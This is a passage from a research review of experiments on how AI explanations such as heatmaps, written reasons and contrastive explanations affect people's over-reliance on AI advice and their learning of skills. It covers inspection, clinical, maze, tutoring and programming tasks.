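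Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a wrong highlight, or may have been trying to avoid the effort of searching 81 bars. Better instructions could address the first problem. The second would be harder to fix, since an inspector who knows that highlights can be wrong may still not have time to search everywhere.

The average benefit would probably survive less accurate highlights. Across all trials in the second experiment, boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, even though 30% of the trials involved a wrong verdict or a misplaced box. A rough break-even point follows from the first two rows of the table. A correct box reduced errors by 30.8 points and a misplaced one added 24.8. If p is the share of boxes that are misplaced, the two effects cancel out when:

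30.8 × (1 − p) = 24.8 × p, so p ≈ 0.55

On moulds that the AI correctly calls faulty, the boxes would do more harm than good only if more than half of them were misplaced. This assumes that people would keep treating the boxes the same way, which is unlikely if most of them were wrong.

Highlights could improve inspectors' overall accuracy and still make them worse at spotting a dangerous defect. If an AI misplaced its highlights mainly on one rare kind of crack, inspectors could miss that crack more often than they would without highlights.

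Heatmaps can also influence how serious a fault seems. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll showed people faulty chocolate bars and asked them to rate each fault and decide whether to discard the bar. Heatmaps made no difference overall, but with them people discarded more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones. Perhaps a large coloured area makes a faint fault look worse, and a small one makes an obvious fault look minor. The bias appeared only when people relied on the heatmap without looking at the original image, so an interface could reduce it by showing the plain photograph first. The same bias could affect an inspector deciding whether a scratch on a part is deep enough to matter.

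### When heatmaps help

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared people with and without heatmaps. Heatmaps helped in 26 of them, had no effect in 33 and did harm in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find, for example, a benefit for one kind of image and harm for another. Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from the totals, which don't reflect the size of each effect. Only six of the 68 studies used experts in the subject of the images.

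How much heatmaps helped depended heavily on the task. They were most useful for examining the AI itself, for example when developers checked whether it had learned to rely on something irrelevant. There, they helped mainly when the AI was wrong. When people had to classify the image themselves, heatmaps helped less often, and only when the AI was right. In one medical study, they led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, since heatmaps helped them accept correct outputs but not reject wrong ones. The factory workers are an exception, though only on those five boards.

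Surprisingly, the quality of the heatmaps often made little difference. In one study, people guessed ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. A difference in the tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the chocolate experiments. Everyone knows where to look on a face, so the hard part is judging age from the wrinkles, whereas the hard part with the chocolate mould was finding the fault. Müller concludes that heatmaps help when people need to know where something is, and a misplaced highlight is also likely to do the most harm in these tasks.

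Inspection usually involves searching for a target, but Müller couldn't properly assess heatmaps for this kind of task because the available studies hadn't separated the benefit of the heatmap from the benefit of having an AI at all. Senoner and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same AI score. This matters because the AI's answer can account for much of the improvement. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) combined the results of studies on classification tasks and found that people did better with explained AI, but that the explanations were not the main reason.

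Several studies in Müller's review supplemented heatmaps with information about what the AI had detected, such as similar images from its training data. In every one, this worked better than a heatmap alone. A novice inspector, for example, might see the highlighted area beside images of three earlier boards with the same cracked joint.

### Working without the AI

Neither of Senoner and colleagues' experiments tested people after taking the AI away. The Siemens workers already knew the job, but the online recruits didn't. Inspecting 200 boards with heatmaps could have taught the recruits where defects tend to occur, or it could equally have taught them to look only at the bright patches. Testing them on more boards with no score or heatmap would have helped to show which they had learned.

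In two studies in Müller's review, people who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell very similar categories apart did better in a later test. Müller thinks heatmaps help here because the distinguishing features are hard to find alone but easy to see once pointed out. Some product defects are probably like this too. However, these learners were not inspectors, and they used the heatmaps to study rather than to get a job done quickly.

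In the first chocolate experiment, participants worked unaided for 30 trials before, between and after the two blocks with AI support. Half had the red boxes in the first block and half in the second, so the middle unaided trials could show whether people who had just used the boxes searched better or worse than people who had not. Müller and colleagues did not report that comparison. They had added the unaided trials for a student project on a different question.

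## Experiments on when explanations make people over-rely on AI

Heatmaps helped the Siemens workers, but the radiologists accepted the AI's wrong outputs at least as often with heatmaps as without. Explanations can expose an AI's mistakes or make them more convincing, and the first large experiments mostly found that they made mistakes more convincing. Later experiments found that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's answer much easier to check. How easy the answer is to check depends on the task and on what the person already knows, so novices are at a disadvantage.

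### When explanations make wrong answers convincing

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI's advice came with an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that these studies were flawed because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, online workers trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI's advice any better.

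Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared. Workers earned money for each correct answer, and those judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

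On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words supported that answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

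The book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews it got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less. Novices may not benefit in this way, because they often can't work out the answer alone.

The researchers also presented the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have become suspicious of the AI's answer without knowing which answer was right.

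In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest why explanations might persuade people regardless of their content. Thinking through every explanation is tiring, so people instead form a general view of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can make it seem competent. Bansal and colleagues' findings fit this account. They analysed comments from participants who had seen explanations, and only 17 of these participants (about 5%) mentioned using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

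Buçinca and colleagues tested whether making people think first would help them use explanations better. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements, and estimated how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

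Two designs displayed all this immediately. Three others used cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. In these, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people accepted its choice 64% of the time with the immediate designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without the AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

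Forcing did not improve overall accuracy either. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% without forcing to 67% with it, so people probably became more willing to reject good advice as well as bad.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted their design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, although average liking and trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people get the whole replacement right only if they enjoyed demanding mental work.

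The experiment shows that people may use the same explanation differently depending on when they see it. It doesn't show that explanations cause over-reliance, because every version of the AI included one. A 30-second wait that is harmless in a nutrition quiz could matter while a tank is losing pressure.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute the idea that people over-rely on AI simply because of how they think. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely gain, and that explanations saved little effort in the tasks used in earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues' reviews were easy to judge without help, and following an explanation for a logic question took roughly as much work as answering it. Vasconcelos and colleagues make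 a similar objection to food tasks. In their view, cognitive forcing works by making it harder to follow the AI without thinking.

The experiments used mazes because checking an answer could be far easier than finding one. Participants had to say which of four exits connected to the start. A simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it recommended. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. A person could follow the path and look for a crossing instead of searching the whole maze.

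The team ran five experiments with a total of 731 online participants. In the first, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), although the researchers had predicted that it would in medium mazes. In large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted wrong exits less often and were more accurate overall.

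The other experiments varied the effort and the reward. A path written as directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than the recommendation alone, presumably because people had to trace it themselves. When the program coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the payment for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, people were willing to give up more of their pay for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones.

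A simple calculation shows how this cost account works. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and each mistake costs the user 20 points. Someone who always accepts its answers will lose an average of:

0.10 × 20 = 2 points per decision

A check that catches every mistake is therefore worth 2 points, which outweighs the effort of checking only if that effort is equivalent to losing less than 2 points. An explanation that reduces the effort from 3 points to 1 makes checking worthwhile, even though the AI is no more accurate. If the effort is already below 2 points, as it probably was in the small mazes, the explanation changes little.

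The same calculation can account for the idea that people treat explanations as a sign of competence. If a fluent explanation convinces someone that the AI is wrong only 4% of the time, checking will seem worth 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points, so they won't check even if doing so loses them only 1 point. The same explanation can therefore make checking easier and make it seem less necessary.

So far the calculation assumes that the check works. But someone who lacks the knowledge to check properly will miss some mistakes and reject some correct answers. Let d be the share of wrong answers that the person catches and corrects, and f the share of right answers that they wrongly reject. If both kinds of mistake cost 20 points, then:

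value of checking = (0.10 × d − 0.90 × f) × 20

An expert who catches 90% of the AI's mistakes and rejects 1% of its correct answers gains 1.62 points by checking. A novice who catches 50% and rejects 5% gains only 0.1 points. If checking deducts 1 point, the expert still benefits from it, but the novice does better by accepting the AI's answer. A novice may therefore over-rely on an AI without being lazy or gullible.

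Higher stakes would give the novice more reason to check the AI's decisions but would not make the checks more accurate. In 1,000 decisions, the novice would correct 50 of the AI's 100 mistakes and introduce 45 new ones, a net reduction of five. If each mistake could injure someone, even that small reduction might justify the effort, but the novice would still need better knowledge or an expert's help to improve on it.

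The maze results may not carry over to such work. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the stakes were low, some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and the explanations were perfect. In the large mazes, each person also saw only three wrong recommendations in the main test. More importantly, a highlighted path contains everything needed to prove the answer wrong, and anyone can recognise a wall. Highlighted pressure readings don't prove that a valve is stuck, and a technician can't use them without knowing what the readings should be.

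### Clinicians with a biased AI

In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with an ordinary AI and three with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased AI predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The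 table shows changes in accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | AI's answer only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased AI did serious harm, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce it. The 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may have helped somewhat, but not enough to undo the harm.

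Some of these heatmaps should have made the AI's error clear. For patients over 80, they could highlight areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. The clinicians presumably knew this, but they also had to realise that a coloured patch over a bone meant the AI was using the bone to make its diagnosis. Jabbour said a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap in the wrong place is as visible as a maze path that goes through a wall, but its meaning is less obvious.

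Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

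A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians' decisions became substantially worse when the AI was wrong and clinicians often could not tell good advice from bad. It also found that explanations sometimes reduced trust in error-prone systems and sometimes led clinicians to accept incorrect advice.

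There is therefore good evidence that wrong advice harms trained workers' decisions, but the effect of explanations on those decisions is less certain. The main experiments on cognitive forcing with AI and on the effort of checking used only online volunteers. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that forcing functions such as checklists and pauses improve clinicians' diagnoses, but that evidence comes from diagnosis without AI.

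### Professionals and novices reading written reasons

Language models can now write a fluent reason for almost any answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that varied in persuasiveness. On average, the explanations made people follow the AI more without making them more accurate. When the explanations were persuasive, people took longer to decide, and fewer people outperformed the AI than when they saw a neutral explanation or only the AI's answer.

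*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Everyone first learned what makes praise effective, such as crediting a student's effort rather than ability. They then judged whether tutors' comments met that standard, with and without advice from the language model GPT-4. The researchers chose the comments so that the AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation could be a written reason, highlighted words or both.

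| What people saw | Tutors wrong when AI was wrong | Novices wrong when AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when AI was right | Novices wrong when AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI's answer only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Answer and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Answer and written reason | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Answer, highlights and reason | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

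The first row gives people's error rates on the same kinds of comment without advice. People working alone were wrong on about half of the comments that the AI got wrong, so the AI's advice did not cause all of the over-reliance in the other rows. Seeing the AI's answer without reasons or highlights raised the error rate on these comments by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for novices. Across both groups, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlights had no significant effect on either.

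Training did not protect the tutors from persuasive text. Adding a written reason to the AI's answer raised their over-reliance by 9 points, compared with about 4 for the novices, who were already following the AI more often. Chen and colleagues did not report whether the difference between these increases was significant.

The tutors may have relied less on the AI because they had more confidence in their own judgement, rather than because they knew more. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of the comments correctly and the novices 71.4%, a difference that was not significant. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether knowledge protects people from over-relying on AI, although it does compare trained workers with novices on the same task.

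The novices followed the AI more often than the tutors did, and on average this helped them. With both kinds of explanation, the novices were right 76.8% of the time and the tutors were right 72.9% of the time, though neither group matched the AI's 80%. If each group kept accepting right and wrong outputs at the rates seen in the experiment, the tutors would be right more often than the novices once the AI's accuracy fell below about 61%, as it might on one rare type of fault.

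People also took longer when they saw an explanation, spending between 10 and 13 seconds on each comment compared with about six or seven when they saw only the AI's answer, but they were not significantly more accurate. This doesn't fit a simple version of the view that people over-rely on AI to save effort. They apparently did make the effort to read the explanations, but may not have been able to check them.

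Pooled results also offer little support for explanations in general. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the study of used-car prices, cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. Haag (2026), in a newer meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, notes that some studies in the literature report improvements while others find negligible or negative effects. An average near zero could combine real benefits in tasks like the large mazes with real harm in tasks like the logic questions.

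### Giving people the evidence

An AI can also show people the evidence behind its answer, so that they don't have to take its explanation on trust. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 online participants. Each person saw eight factual claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and stated its certainty. Participants could open the two documents the model had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or "do more research".

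One group saw written reasons for the verdict. A second saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, for example because the documents conflicted. The third saw only the verdict and the certainty figure.

| | Reasons for verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | Verdict and certainty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

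The groups did not differ significantly. All three groups relied on the model's correct verdicts about twice as often as on its wrong ones, and participants found the documents the most useful source of information. Some said a mismatch between the explanation and the documents had helped them spot the model's mistakes.

Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much seeing them helped. The option to do more research probably helped too, because people could reject a verdict without knowing the right answer. A technician in an emergency may not have that option, unless an expert is available to take over.

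Easy access to the documents also mattered. They were on the same screen as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. Even so, written explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

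*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis on how to produce and evaluate explanations, includes this same experiment. Sun treats an explanation's faithfulness as separate from whether people find it understandable and whether it helps them achieve their goal. People can check a clear but unfaithful explanation against original documents or sensor readings.

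Novices may still struggle to use that evidence in specialist work. The claims in Warren and colleagues' experiment were about everyday subjects, and anyone who could read the documents could compare them with the verdict. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy on a classification task, particularly among non-experts.

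A new technician who sees the raw pressure readings beside a diagnosis of "stuck valve" may not know which reading is abnormal. The display could help by showing the normal range beside each reading, much as the Siemens inspectors had a photograph of a good board. It could also list the readings to expect from a leak or a faulty sensor, so that the technician could compare the possible causes without having to remember the pattern for each. The ranges and patterns would have to come from a reliable source other than the AI that made the diagnosis.

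## Experiments on what people learn from AI advice

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from an AI's advice without setting out to, as a new technician often does when a colleague explains why the pressure is falling. The experiments on over-reliance couldn't show this because they measured decisions only while the AI was available. Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned from an AI's explanation if they had to work out the answer from it, but learned nothing measurable when the AI also recommended an answer. Other researchers have since found gaps between assisted and unassisted performance in programming and games. One team has also found a kind of explanation that teaches people even alongside a recommendation.

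### Explanations without a recommendation

The idea came partly from research on navigation aids. In one study that Gajos and Mamykina cite, all participants saw their position on a map, and some also saw arrows showing where to turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but the people without arrows learned more.

For their own experiments, Gajos and Mamykina showed people pictures and descriptions of two meals and asked which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, mixed in with questions about other facts:

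1. Before: people answered without help and found out only whether they were right.
2. During: people answered with some form of help.
3. After: people answered a new question about the same fact, again without help.

Each participant answered 24 questions about eight facts, and the kind of help they got varied randomly from fact to fact. For some facts, participants were told only whether their answer was right. For others, they also read the fact after answering. For the rest, they received advice from a simulated AI, and the experiments differed mainly in the form of this advice.

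The researchers measured learning as a share of the improvement that was possible:

learning = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Someone who improved from 40% to 60% would get 0.33, because they gained 20 of the 60 points available. If the score fell, the researchers divided the fall by the starting score. They calculated the immediate benefit in the same way, using the "during" questions.

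| What the AI showed | Immediate benefit of the AI | Learning from the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, but after people had answered | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

The AI improved people's choices in all three experiments. In the first, with 251 people, participants learned no more from a recommendation and explanation than from feedback on whether they were right. In the second, 268 people chose a meal, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer, but again they learned no more than from that feedback. In the third, the AI gave 221 people a fact without a recommendation, for instance that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and they had to work out which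 meal it favoured. They learned significantly more than from the feedback alone. A replication with either 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both figures) confirmed the result.

In the second experiment, answering before seeing the AI's advice produced no measurable learning. This is surprising because answering first seems an obvious way to combine advice with practice, and it was one of the cognitive forcing designs that reduced over-reliance. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may make people more likely to stick to their own judgement without getting them to combine it with the AI's information.

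People did learn from the same facts when they received them as feedback on an answer. Perhaps people pay more attention to a correction than to optional advice. They also knew that the AI could be wrong, so they could not be sure from its advice whether they had made a mistake. If that uncertainty is the reason, a training system should tell learners for certain whether they were right. Sherlock could do this because its designers had chosen the fault.

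The simulated AI was never wrong. This strengthens the first two results, since even perfect advice didn't teach people. But it limits the third, because nobody knows what people would have learned from an explanation that contained a mistake.

Gajos and Mamykina also never compared explanations with and without a recommendation in the same experiment. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid online workers. The replication used only volunteers, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result. Green arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone, which may have made people read it more carefully, and to the recommended answer otherwise.

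### Explaining a likely mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the AI's recommendation but changed the explanation. Most explanations give only the reasons for the AI's answer. The team wanted to explain why that answer was better than the one the person probably had in mind.

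Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The system worked in four steps:

1. One model scored each exercise for that person, using weights learned from an exercise scientist's choices. The exercise with the highest score was the recommendation.
2. A second model used the same factors but had learned its weights from ordinary people's choices. It predicted the wrong answer that people were most likely to give.
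3. The program compared the two exercises on each factor.
4. The language model GPT-4 turned the differences into a short explanation.

The score for each exercise was a weighted sum:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Each g describes how well the exercise suits the person in one respect, such as intensity or flexibility, and each w is the importance of that factor. The comparison in step 3 used the expert's weights:

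difference on a factor = w × (g for the recommendation − g for the likely mistake)

A positive difference favours the recommendation, and the explanation leaves out factors on which the difference is zero. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system predicted that many people would choose resistance training, but it recommended Pilates. Its explanation was that resistance training may build muscle better but Pilates does more for flexibility.

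The analysis covered 628 people recruited online. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help the researchers had randomly assigned them, then five more alone. The table shows how many of the last five they got right, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
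| Recommendation contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the person's own answer | 43% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the predicted mistake | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted mistake than from a one-sided explanation, and they did about as well while the AI was available (56% and 58% correct). So a recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. It is less clear whether predicting the mistake helped. The difference between a predicted and a random alternative was not significant (p = 0.09), and a contrast with the person's actual answer did no better than one with a predicted answer. Much of the benefit may have come from simply comparing two options.

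The comparisons with people who had no AI are weaker, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from only the groups with AI. This may have made those groups look better, but it should matter less when comparing kinds of explanation.

This AI recommended the right exercise in 71.4% of cases. When it was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. They were right only 14% of the time on those questions, compared with 29% for people without AI. The contrast was unlikely to help them, because the alternative it offered was even worse than the wrong recommendation. An explanation can therefore improve someone's skill on average and still mislead them in a particular case. Even the best group got fewer than half the answers right on their own.

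### When people decide how much help to get

Users of assistants based on language models can choose to ask for an explanation or a finished answer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this choice with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

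The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish significantly faster. The paper and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme the research was part of, both give the gap as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with it.

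Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups by how they used it. Twelve people asked only about concepts, or asked for explanations as well as code, and their groups' average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. Another twelve relied heavily on the AI to write or debug their code, and their groups' averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Each group had only two to seven members, and because people chose how to use the assistant, those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

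In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point. A request for help revealed the correct position of one object, without explanation. The researchers randomly assigned people to have no help, to lose 0.1 points per request or to lose 0.18 points per request.

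| Help available | Increase in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 1.32 |

This order is what we would expect if easy help hinders learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the cheap-help and no-help groups was significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10). In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-help group. At least 30 of the 82 people who could buy help never did, so the averages may understate its effect on those who used it.

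*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the board game Othello, in which the player with more discs at the end wins. In one endgame, 111 people played with a chat assistant and another 100 played without AI. The program gave the assistant the best next move, so the assistant rarely had to work one out. People with the assistant averaged 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without it. Everyone then played two similar endgames alone. The people who had used the assistant averaged only 0.25 discs more, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09). They still rated their own success in these games significantly higher than the other group did, so learners' confidence is a poor guide to whether a system has taught them anything.

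In these games, the assistant could either name a move or describe the state of the board. Wu and colleagues cite a chess study by Stefanos Poulidis and others in which the effects of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or directed their attention. A maintenance assistant could likewise point to an unusual reading without naming the faulty part.

In a longer study, people seemed to get worse at telling real news from fake on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news pictures and headlines were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*). In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage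 points, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

The AI may not have caused this fall. Every participant used it, so there was no comparison group, and accuracy might have fallen anyway, perhaps because people grew tired or the later items were harder. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the AI that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that people did not improve, despite being corrected in three sessions.

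*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments, in which AI can improve performance but leave later unassisted ability unchanged or worse, though much depends on the design. It also notes that this evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### Does learning depend on effort?

A common explanation for these results is that people learn by working things out, so they learn less when the AI does the work for them. The evidence for this is mixed. Several of the experiments randomly assigned the kind of help, access to it or its price, so they can show whether these affected learning, but none randomly assigned how hard people thought.

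The evidence on effort is mostly correlational. In the puzzle experiment, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved slightly more, while the number of requests made no difference. In Othello, people who explained their thinking to the assistant more often did better alone later (a correlation of 0.36). People who asked for the answer more often scored higher while the assistant was available but did worse alone later (−0.22). Gajos and Mamykina found that people who enjoy demanding mental work learned more from explanations alone, scoring 0.388 compared with 0.255 for the rest.

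Curious people may both think harder and learn more, whatever the AI does. Li and colleagues tried to rule out differences in initial skill by controlling for people's self-rated skill, whether their first move (made before the assistant was available) was the best one, and how confident they were in it. The link with thinking aloud remained, but they acknowledge that it could still reflect a general tendency to engage with the game.

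In a much larger study, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them went on to contests that ban AI. The patterns were consistent with those contests selecting for people who used AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. But the study has the same weakness, because Yao did not assign anyone to use AI in either way.

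The evidence from ordinary teaching is better. Li and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain the material to themselves moderately improved their learning. To test this with AI advice, researchers could give all participants the same assistant and require a randomly chosen half to explain their reasoning before each reply.

Effort alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. People who chose a meal before seeing the AI's advice made an effort but didn't learn. Programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it. In the exercise experiment, people learned more from some explanations than from others, but did not rate the task as more demanding with those explanations. What people think about may matter more. Those who saw only the fact about milk had to use it to choose a meal, whereas those who also saw a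 recommendation could accept or reject the recommendation without using the fact.

### How close this is to dangerous work

The experiment closest to control-room work is *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024). Its 55 participants had 30 minutes to learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant by moving rods and adding water. Forty-four of them could ask a computer or a humanoid robot what it would do next and why, while the other 11 had no adviser. The adviser chose actions by working through a series of conditions. Its explanations were faithful because they gave one of those conditions as the reason, for example that the water in the steam generator had fallen to 25 or below.

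The people without an adviser did better on a written test than three of the four groups that had one, mainly on questions about how the plant would behave in a given situation. But they did no better when running the plant in a final ten-minute session. A quiz, such as the one Shen and Tamkin used, may therefore not show how well someone can do the job.

During training, the people without an adviser had also damaged the simulated plant more often. They may have learned from those mistakes, or they may have had more practice, since they took more actions and didn't have to wait for spoken answers. The groups had only 11 people each, and the two groups that used the computer were in Germany while the others were in Italy. The experiment can't show whether the adviser hindered learning, but it suggests that trainees should be free to make mistakes, which is possible only on a simulator.

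The other tasks share some features with real work. Choosing an exercise involves weighing competing needs, and Buçinca and colleagues designed the task to resemble choosing a medical treatment. Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned the kind of tool they might have to learn at work, but they had no lasting need for it and were told to finish as fast as possible. A trainee whose job depends on a skill might study the explanations more closely, though pressure to get a plant running again could have the opposite effect.

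Most of these experiments also lasted about an hour or less and tested people immediately afterwards, whereas Sherlock's learners practised for about 20 hours and took another test months later. In the meal and puzzle experiments, the AI was always right. Experiments with medical novices on real scans are a more demanding test because real advisers make mistakes.

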